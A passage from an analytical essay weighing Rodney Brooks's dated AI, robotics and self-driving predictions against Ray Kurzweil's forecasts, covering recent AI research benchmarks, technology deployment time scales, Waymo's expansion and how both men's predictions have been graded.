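| 2008 | AI with thought and consciousness recognisably like ours | Not before 2030 |
| 2008 | Four abilities of young children | Perhaps 10 years, perhaps 100 |
| 2017 | Machines as intelligent and as conscious as people | Well over 100 years |
| 2017 | Machines as intelligent and as conscious as dogs | Perhaps 50 to 100 years |
| 2018 | AI with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 |
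| 2018 | A robot that seems as intelligent as a dog | Not before 2048 |
| 2018 | A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 |

In 2008, Brooks's earliest possible date was only one year after Kurzweil's. "Not before 2030" is a lower limit, so it doesn't contradict what he wrote in 2017, but by then he had clearly become much more pessimistic. He gave IEEE Spectrum no reason for the change.

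Brooks's forecast differs from Kurzweil's partly because they answered different questions. IEEE Spectrum asked when computers would be as capable as the brain. Kurzweil answered that by 2029 they would match people in the areas where people were still ahead. Brooks rewrote the question to ask about machines "as intelligent and as conscious as humans", which is a harder target. This rewording doesn't explain why Brooks's own date changed, since his 2008 forecast had also included consciousness.

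Adding consciousness also makes the forecast very hard to check. In 2008 Koch and Tononi proposed testing a machine for consciousness by showing it a picture and asking for a concise description, which no machine could then provide. Chatbots now do this routinely, but hardly anyone thinks this settles whether they are conscious. Brooks criticises claims about future AI that no evidence could refute, but if machines matched people at every task in 2029, he could still maintain that they weren't conscious.

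The four childlike abilities give a better test: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Brooks explains each in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV* (2018). At one talk, he showed a two-year-old girl a key she had never seen before, and she told him it was a key. For social understanding, he cites an experiment in which a child watches someone see a toy elephant in one box and leave the room. The experimenter then moves the elephant to another box and asks the child where that person will look for it. An eight-year-old knows that the person will look in the first box.

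Eighteen years after Brooks set these goals, AI has come close to the two that people can test through a screen and keyboard: recognising objects and understanding language. A chatbot can also solve the elephant puzzle. Robots are nowhere near being able to tie shoelaces, eat with chopsticks and put on clothes in any home, as a six-year-old can.

In 2018 Brooks ruled out formal tests because researchers learn to pass them, so he would not accept the elephant puzzle as proof of social understanding. He asked instead what well-informed people would conclude after long experience with both the AI and children of the right age. This sensibly guards against mistaking performance for competence, but it leaves the result to opinion. He also said in 2018 that a machine with all four abilities would still be only a small part of the way to human-level intelligence, whereas in 2008 he had said only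 that any machine with such intelligence must have them.

### Programming, mathematics and AI research

In 2017, Brooks wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. He concluded that AI was far from being able to improve itself by rewriting its own code, an ability that many accounts of the singularity require.

AI passed that student long ago. METR's time horizon measures the tasks AI can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that the horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, a 1,440-fold increase in about four years. Clark adds that AI companies increasingly have their models write the tests and check the code too.

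When Brooks first used ChatGPT, while adapting a compiler to Apple's new chips, it gave him detailed instructions for calling library functions that didn't exist. Later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he credited coding assistants with "real progress" but called programming a narrow field. But Brooks himself had used programming to measure how far AI was from improving itself, though it may be narrow compared with everything people do.

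OpenAI has published new results on long-standing open problems in mathematics, with advances in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory. Brooks's point about suitcase words matters little here, because a proof can be correct whether or not people agree that the model "reasons".

AI is less reliable at AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. If agents complete about half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, their time horizon on this work is roughly three hours, a quarter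 of what METR measured for an older model on tidier tasks.

AI agents do worse when success can't be defined exactly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

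Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars to work on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors reviewed what the agents wrote and rejected both attempts. The agents proposed some directions that impressed these reviewers, but soon dropped them because of results from poor or artificial data. When their own automated reviews found faults, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Both attempts ended with more than half of the budget for AI use unspent.

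Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. Still, the agents' mistakes fit Brooks's warning against inferring competence from performance. Most people would assume that a researcher with such good ideas also knew how to test them.

How much does this slow AI progress? Kirgis and colleagues appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

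1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI did 80% of research a hundred times faster, research as a whole would speed up only 4.8 times, and no further speedup of that 80% could make the whole more than five times faster. This is a serious objection to the idea that AI research will suddenly run away once machines do most of it. But it doesn't support Brooks's estimate much, because at 4.8 times the old speed, a century of research would take about 21 years.

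### The route through text

Developers produced these results by training models on text instead of copying the brain, a method neither man expected. Brooks was therefore right in 2002 that Kurzweil lacked a workable plan for the software.

But Brooks was also wrong about what was missing. The models that write software and prove theorems have no hormones or bodies, and their developers did not have to discover "the juice". Brooks criticises their artificial neurons as a type that dates from 1960 and is extraordinarily primitive compared with real ones. The models' success with such simple neurons suggests that intelligence needs less biological detail than he thought, provided that developers can supply enough computing power and text. On this point the evidence favours Kurzweil's general view that computing power was the main obstacle, though not his account of how engineers would use it.

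Brooks has two good replies. The first is that people with bodies wrote the text that models learn from, so a model may learn secondhand what those people learned through their bodies. If so, text should help least with skills that people seldom put into words, such as gripping a wet plate, and robots lack those skills. The second reply, about reliability, is that a language model learns which word is likely to come next, not facts about the world, and therefore produces something that sounds like an answer. Brooks thinks developers now gain more by constraining models with other software than by training them further.

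In 2018, Brooks asked machine learning enthusiasts whether they would want the tax authorities to replace their spreadsheets with a neural network that had studied millions of examples. Today's agents often handle exact calculations by writing a small program and running it. Ordinary software still does the calculation, as Brooks wanted, but a network trained on text now decides which calculation to do.

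He was less accurate about the effects of research money. A reader of the 2017 essay asked whether the money going into AI might speed it up, as the space race had done for rockets. Brooks answered that deep learning was "only a sliver" of what human-level AI would take, and that the money might even slow progress by drawing researchers away from the next big idea. Nobody knows what those researchers would otherwise have found, but heavy spending on deep learning since then has produced most of the abilities described above.

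### Four speeds of change

Even if machines reach human level on Kurzweil's date, the world may not change soon afterwards. In August 2026, Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, distinguished four processes that people often confuse:

- **Research.** A new idea usually takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Scientists published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943, and neural networks didn't take over image labelling until 2012. After that comes a gold rush, with major improvements every six months or so.
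- **Hype.** This can appear in months. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, and a year later could hardly find a bus with an AI advertisement about anything else.
- **Deployment at scale.** Software typically takes twenty years or more to go from a well-engineered product to mass use, and hardware takes longer.
- **Economic change.** Technologies such as domestic electricity and container shipping reshaped the economy only after more than fifty years of continuous use at scale.

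His example for software is Linux, a free version of Unix, the operating system Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Linux appeared in 1991, and every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. Linux now runs on most of the computers behind online services and on billions of mobile devices.

Factories adopt new technology even more slowly. Their main control devices are programmable logic controllers, which manufacturers introduced in 1968 to replace electromechanical relays. In 2017, Brooks found that engineers still programmed them as if they were networks of 24-volt relays, even in new factories. To change how a production line worked, consultants spent weeks studying the existing setup and designing a new layout, and then tradespeople rewired the line. One large manufacturer of the equipment aimed for three software upgrades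 every twenty years. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks also recalls that a method for robot map-making he published in 1985 took about thirty years to become practical.

If we count from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Brooks's rules of thumb put mass use of language models in about 2042 and a reshaped economy in the 2090s. These dates conflict with nearly everything Kurzweil expects between 2029 and 2045. They don't affect his forecast for 2029 itself, which is about what machines will be able to do.

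So far, AI has spread very unevenly. People at the companies that build it adopted it almost at once. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users used up to $23,000 worth a day, according to Udinmwen. Outside those companies, the effects were harder to see. OpenAI admitted in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that after computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, "not much about the world changed". This is a year-old impression rather than a measurement, though OpenAI had good reason to claim the opposite.

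Brooks may still be too rigid about how long technology takes to spread. When a reader suggested that it now spreads faster, perhaps in ten years instead of twenty to fifty, Brooks accused the reader of wanting to live in a special time, which doesn't address the suggestion. In the same essay he grants that extra copies of software cost nothing to make, but says that software still spreads slowly because some businesses wait to see how others get on and some don't want to change how they work. These reasons apply less to people choosing for themselves, and most people who want a chatbot already own a phone. Microsoft is also an odd company to judge the spread of Linux by, because it sold the main competing system and had good reason to adopt Linux late.

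The first error Brooks describes, which he takes from the futurist Roy Amara, gives another reason for doubt. Amara's law is that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Brooks's example is GPS. The American military began launching GPS satellites in 1978 and nearly cancelled the program several times before it became indispensable. Another reader objected that exponential growth follows this same pattern, slow at first and then faster than anyone predicted. Brooks thinks people probably underestimate AI's long-run effects, but he disagrees with Kurzweil about how long the long run is.

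Unlike the technologies in Brooks's examples, AI might help to install itself. The economist Robin Hanson told IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that once computers were as capable as brains, factories could make them so fast that the economy might double every month. In Brooks's factory example, an AI agent could perhaps do the consultants' work in an afternoon, but the tradespeople would still take as long as ever to rewire the line. By Amdahl's law, their work would limit how much faster the whole job could be done. AI would need robot hands to speed up the rewiring, and Brooks predicts that the hands of working robots will still be "pathetic" compared with human hands after 2036.

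## Brooks's dated predictions and how they have fared

On 1 January 2018, Brooks posted 43 predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight. He promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will have just turned 95. He complained that pundits could make wild forecasts about AI without being held responsible, and he wanted readers to be able to hold him to his own.

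Brooks dated his predictions in three ways. NET 2028 means that something will happen no earlier than 2028, and BY 2028 means that it will have happened by then. NIML, "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050. A few predictions have both a NET and a BY date, giving a window.

Brooks based his dates partly on how much of the technology already existed. Carmakers had a century's experience of making most parts of an electric car, so he put electric cars among the easier technologies. Nobody had built most of the parts of a hyperloop, a proposed system for sending passenger capsules through tubes hundreds of miles long, so he marked it NIML ("not in my lifetime"). He also allowed for slow adoption, but warned that even dates that do so can be too optimistic. His example was IPv6, a new internet addressing system that engineers defined in 1996. By his usual reasoning, everyone would have been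 using it by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 it carried little more than a fifth of traffic even in the best category.

### The scores so far

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) explains that he scores his predictions by colour: green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. A "no earlier than" (NET) 2019 prediction turns green if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2018. If it still hasn't happened years later, he may change the colour to pale blue. He had done this to one car prediction by the time he counted 14 greens, one red and one blue.

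In January 2026, Brooks concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. In July, he judged seven more predictions before their dates arrived, which left 19 open, including five labeled NIML ("not in my lifetime"). Six were NET ("no earlier than") predictions about things he was sure would not happen before the dates he gave. The seventh was that tourists would be making short trips into space more than once a week by 2026. He got that wrong because both companies that sell such trips have paused them.

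Brooks says he has never changed the original wording or dates, but he has made at least one slip. He originally gave NET 2022 for the first driverless taxi service in a major US city, but his 2025 and 2026 tables list NET 2021. This doesn't affect the score, because he thinks no service had qualified by the end of 2023.

### Driverless taxis

Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not be "in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities" before 2028. At the start of 2026, Alphabet's Waymo was operating in five US cities and had promised five more. In July, Brooks reasoned that even if Waymo doubled to ten cities in 2026, it could not grow fivefold in 2027, so he marked the prediction correct 18 months early.

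Waymo has grown faster than Brooks assumed. It reached 14 cities on 2 September, when it began opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By mid-October, anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride, according to Waymo (2026, *From the road*). Waymo then added nearly 250 square miles across five of its existing areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

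If Waymo keeps adding nine cities every eight months, it will have about 32 at the end of 2027, and Brooks will be right. He will be wrong if the number of cities instead keeps growing by the same percentage, because it will then pass 50 in about July 2027. Linear growth seems more likely, because each new city needs cars, depots and staff. Still, Brooks treated the question as settled based on a growth estimate that was out of date within two months.

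Brooks had predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked in a major city, even within a restricted area, before 2032. In January 2025, he admitted that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like such a service, eight years early. He introduced a new category, "hemming and hawing", rather than mark himself too pessimistic. It covers cases where something seems to have arrived early but differs from what its promoters had promised.

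His reason is that people still help the cars. When a Waymo gets stuck, a remote worker can tell it to go round a parked truck or ignore a dead traffic light. Other workers earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests for human confirmation that replies were delayed and waiting cars blocked junctions. Brooks argues that such help reduces the main economic advantage of a driverless taxi, which is not having to pay a driver.

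One reader accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" over this in the Hacker News discussion *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, pointing out that Waymo reported about one disengagement per 10,000 miles in 2024. Another replied that a disengagement means a return to full manual control, so the figure leaves out remote advice. Brooks believes the cars get remote advice every few miles, but Waymo doesn't publish the rate. The critic agreed that a car needing help every 10 to 20 minutes wouldn't qualify.

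Brooks had raised this objection before Waymo succeeded, writing in January 2019 that a driverless taxi could have no human driving it "or even operating it remotely". But Waymo's remote staff give advice and don't steer. Brooks also agreed in July to count Waymo-style services towards the 50 cities. By that rule, San Francisco's service should count too, and his 2032 prediction should be marked red. He was about eight years too pessimistic about the service that passengers can buy, though he was right about the technology that companies had promised.

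### Electric cars

Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. He remembers people on Twitter calling this far too pessimistic, and a reader under the original post bet that electric cars would reach 50% by 2030. Their share rose from 5.3% in early 2022 to a record 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025, when buyers rushed to use a federal tax credit before it ended. For 2025 as a whole, it was below 8.5%. Brooks marked his prediction correct (green) in July 2026, six months early, because sales could not triple by the end of the year.

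Brooks is certainly right, but he now calls the date "wildly optimistic". In January 2025 he estimated that the share was doubling every four or five years. At that rate, it would reach 30% between 2032 and 2034, and sales have weakened since that estimate. A forecast that is off by at least five years therefore gets the same green mark as one that is exactly right.

### Robots in homes and factories

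Brooks also predicted when a robot would be able to "navigate around just about any US home", including its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. No demonstration had satisfied him by July 2026, so he was right about the first date. Amazon's Astro and Matic's robot vacuum navigate houses well but can't manage a single step.

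Small four-legged robots can climb steps, but Brooks excludes them because they can't do anything useful and their fast-moving legs are unsafe around children. The critic on Hacker News correctly objected that neither condition was in the original prediction. A defender gave a better reason to exclude them: they charge through clutter, while the prediction was about finding a way around it.

The most publicised robots are humanoids. One company's chief executive expects them to be in 10% of US households by 2030. In January, Brooks wrote that humanoids had done no practical work, ran for minutes on a battery and couldn't get up after a fall. He added that a remote operator controlled their hands in every live demonstration.

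The claim about practical work is already out of date. In November, Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept in a factory, which is far more orderly than a home. General-purpose language models are less reliable at controlling robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

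Neither test involved a robot finding its way around an unfamiliar house with stairs. Brooks thinks the 2030 and 2035 dates are "in real danger" of being too early. Two of the predictions he settled in July concern similar skills. He is sure that no robot on the market before 2028 will help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, or carry a parcel from a van through the front door.

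### The "next big thing"

Brooks also predicted that a "generally agreed upon 'next big thing' in AI beyond deep learning" would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He added that someone was already working on it and that papers about it already existed. He now says this was the large language model (LLM). ChatGPT dominated discussion of AI in 2023, and Google researchers had published the key paper in 2017. Brooks admits that he had no idea the breakthrough would be LLMs and that he was lucky with the date.

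But LLMs are deep learning, so they can't literally be beyond it. Brooks himself describes them as the same kind of neural network with many more layers. His best defence is a reply he wrote under the original post, after a reader named Yann objected that deep learning would not go away. Brooks answered that he only meant its hype bubble would burst and AI would get a "new poster child". LLMs fit that description, because most people now associate AI with chatbots, but the bubble around deep learning grew instead of bursting.

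Brooks also failed to recognise the next big thing in AI, whose arrival he had predicted. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) saw no real candidate for it. In the same post he dismissed OpenAI's language model GPT-3, endorsed a comparison with a ouija board and wrote that its rants would keep it out of any serious product. Less than two years later, OpenAI built ChatGPT on an improved version of GPT-3.

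### How hard a test is this?

A NET ("no earlier than") prediction comes true whether the event happens a year after its date or never. Only a BY date can show that Brooks expected something too soon. Just nine of his 43 predictions have a BY date, and one of those has two, making ten in all.

| Prediction | BY | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Academics discuss the limits of deep learning | 2017 | Already happening when he wrote |
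| The technical press reports those limits | 2018 | Right |
| The popular press says deep learning's era is over | 2020 | Right, according to Brooks |
| A private company flies people to the edge of space | 2018 | Right |
| A US rocket takes people into orbit | 2021 | Right |
| A second US company does the same | 2022 | Too optimistic |
| Tourists fly to the edge of space more than weekly | 2026 | Too optimistic |
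| The "next big thing" in AI arrives | 2027 | Right, according to Brooks |
| A major city reserves a large area for driverless cars | 2031 | Open |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2040 | Open |

Brooks has been right on six predictions and wrong on two, but the date for one of the six had already passed when he published it. Two more of the six are right only if graded generously. One of these was that the popular press would say the era of deep learning was over. As evidence, he relied on stories such as one in The Economist about AI's limitations, which falls well short of that claim. The sample is too small to show that he can time events well.

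Brooks can fairly defend his NET dates on the grounds that he was answering people who promised things soon. He keeps a list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his definition none has come true. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028", for example, directly contradicts a carmaker's promise of full autonomy by 2021, and the carmaker was wrong. NET predictions can also fail, as his 2032 one arguably has. Although they are good evidence that other people were too optimistic, they give little indication of when anything will happen.

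He gives no probabilities either. Forecasters commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>,

where *p* is the probability they gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Nobody can calculate this for Brooks, or check his calibration, which would mean seeing whether the things he considered 80% likely happened about 80% of the time. A prediction that he thought barely more likely than not looks the same in his tables as one that he thought certain.

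Brooks's choice of subjects matters more for his argument with Kurzweil. Of his 14 predictions about AI and robotics, six concern robots, six concern the opinions of academics, investors and the press, one concerns a conversational agent, and one concerns an AI at the level of a mouse. None concerns programming, mathematics or scientific research, where AI has since advanced fastest, so a good score is little evidence that Brooks was right to expect slow progress in those fields.

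Brooks says he sticks to subjects he knows. In 2018 he nearly predicted when Bitcoin, then at about $13,000, would fall to $200, but he left the prediction out because he had no expertise in Bitcoin. This was sensible, but it also shows how forecasters can improve their records by choosing what to predict. Brooks also admits that he missed the growth in flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, from a total of 46 by the start of 2018 to 582 by January 2026, or about 38% a year. He had made no specific prediction about it, so the miss doesn't count against his record.

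Brooks also doesn't score the predictions he makes outside his tables. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), a friendly account of his sixth scorecard, quotes him warning that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner". Nearly three years later, it hasn't come. Brooks said only that it might, but a reader who had acted on his warning would have done badly.

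Brooks also grades his own predictions. In an earlier Hacker News discussion, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), one reader said that a credible scorecard belongs on an independent forecasting site such as Metaculus, and another found his treatment of Waymo self-congratulatory. Both were brief, anonymous comments rather than systematic assessments. Brooks does leave his original post online for anyone to check, and his grades don't always favour him. He had expected a conversational agent with long-term context to be in use by 2025, and marked this too optimistic because LLMs lacked a proper memory of past events. Some chatbots could already carry information from one conversation to the next, so a more lenient grader might have marked the prediction correct. He also refused to accept Covid as an excuse for other people's late technologies, because he argues that forecasters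 underestimate the unexpected.

### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil has also graded his own predictions, more generously than Brooks graded his. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong, and claimed a success rate of 86%.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 independently. *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013) reported that fewer than half of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the predictions for 2019, and volunteers rated more than half of them plainly false. Kurzweil had expected much of this technology too soon, the error Brooks accuses forecasters of making.

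Comparing the two men's percentages of correct predictions would be unfair, because Kurzweil mostly predicted that things would exist by a certain year and Brooks mostly predicted that they wouldn't. Most ambitious technologies don't arrive in any given year, so a forecaster who keeps saying "not yet" will usually be right.

Kurzweil has also made a bet with better rules than his or Brooks's list of predictions, because the deadline and test are fixed and a panel of judges, not either bettor, decides the result. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet him $20,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Three judges will each question the machine and three people by text, for two hours apiece. Kurzweil wins if the machine convinces at least two judges that it is human and ranks at least as high for humanness as two of the three people.

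Recent forecasts of AI have mostly underestimated progress, unlike Kurzweil's for 2019, which overestimated it. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in October and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. The public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

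Brooks's rule that everything takes longer than people think has worked well for cars and robots but badly for what software can do. Eighteen months is too short to test a forecast for 2029 or 2045, but it is long enough to show that habitual scepticism can lead to errors as serious as those caused by optimism.

### Five predictions for 2026 to 2035

Because few of his 2018 dates remained, Brooks published a new set in 2025. The list comes from Brooks, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, and runs to 1 January 2036:

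- Successful quantum computers will simulate physical systems directly, mainly for materials science and physics, and won't run conventional programs.
- Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States. Their profits will depend on how often people have to intervene.
- Robot hands in everyday use will still be "pathetic". Walking humanoids will be too dangerous to stand near unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems.
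- Researchers will develop several promising alternatives to today's simple artificial neurons, but no clear winner will have emerged.
- LLMs will need to explain which data led to their answers, and companies will compete over ways to keep them under control.

In January 2025, Brooks had said the new set would give readers plenty to check over the decade. None of its five predictions is dated before 2036, and several will be hard to score even then. People can disagree about when a robot hand stops being pathetic, and Waymo doesn't publish the intervention rate that Brooks calls the key metric.

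Brooks mistakenly wrote in his review of the quantum prediction that quantum computers had factored a 35-bit number by late 2024. A reader on Hacker News checked the paper he cited and found that it referred to the number 35, which has six bits. The correction helps his argument, since it means conventional uses of quantum computers have progressed much more slowly than he thought.

The prediction about artificial neurons is the most useful of the five because it can fail in two ways. Researchers may find no good alternatives, or one may completely displace the current neurons. Brooks expects a serious search for alternatives because training a leading model costs billions of dollars and the finished model is too large for a phone or a robot. But on his usual time scales, no replacement would reach mass use within ten years.
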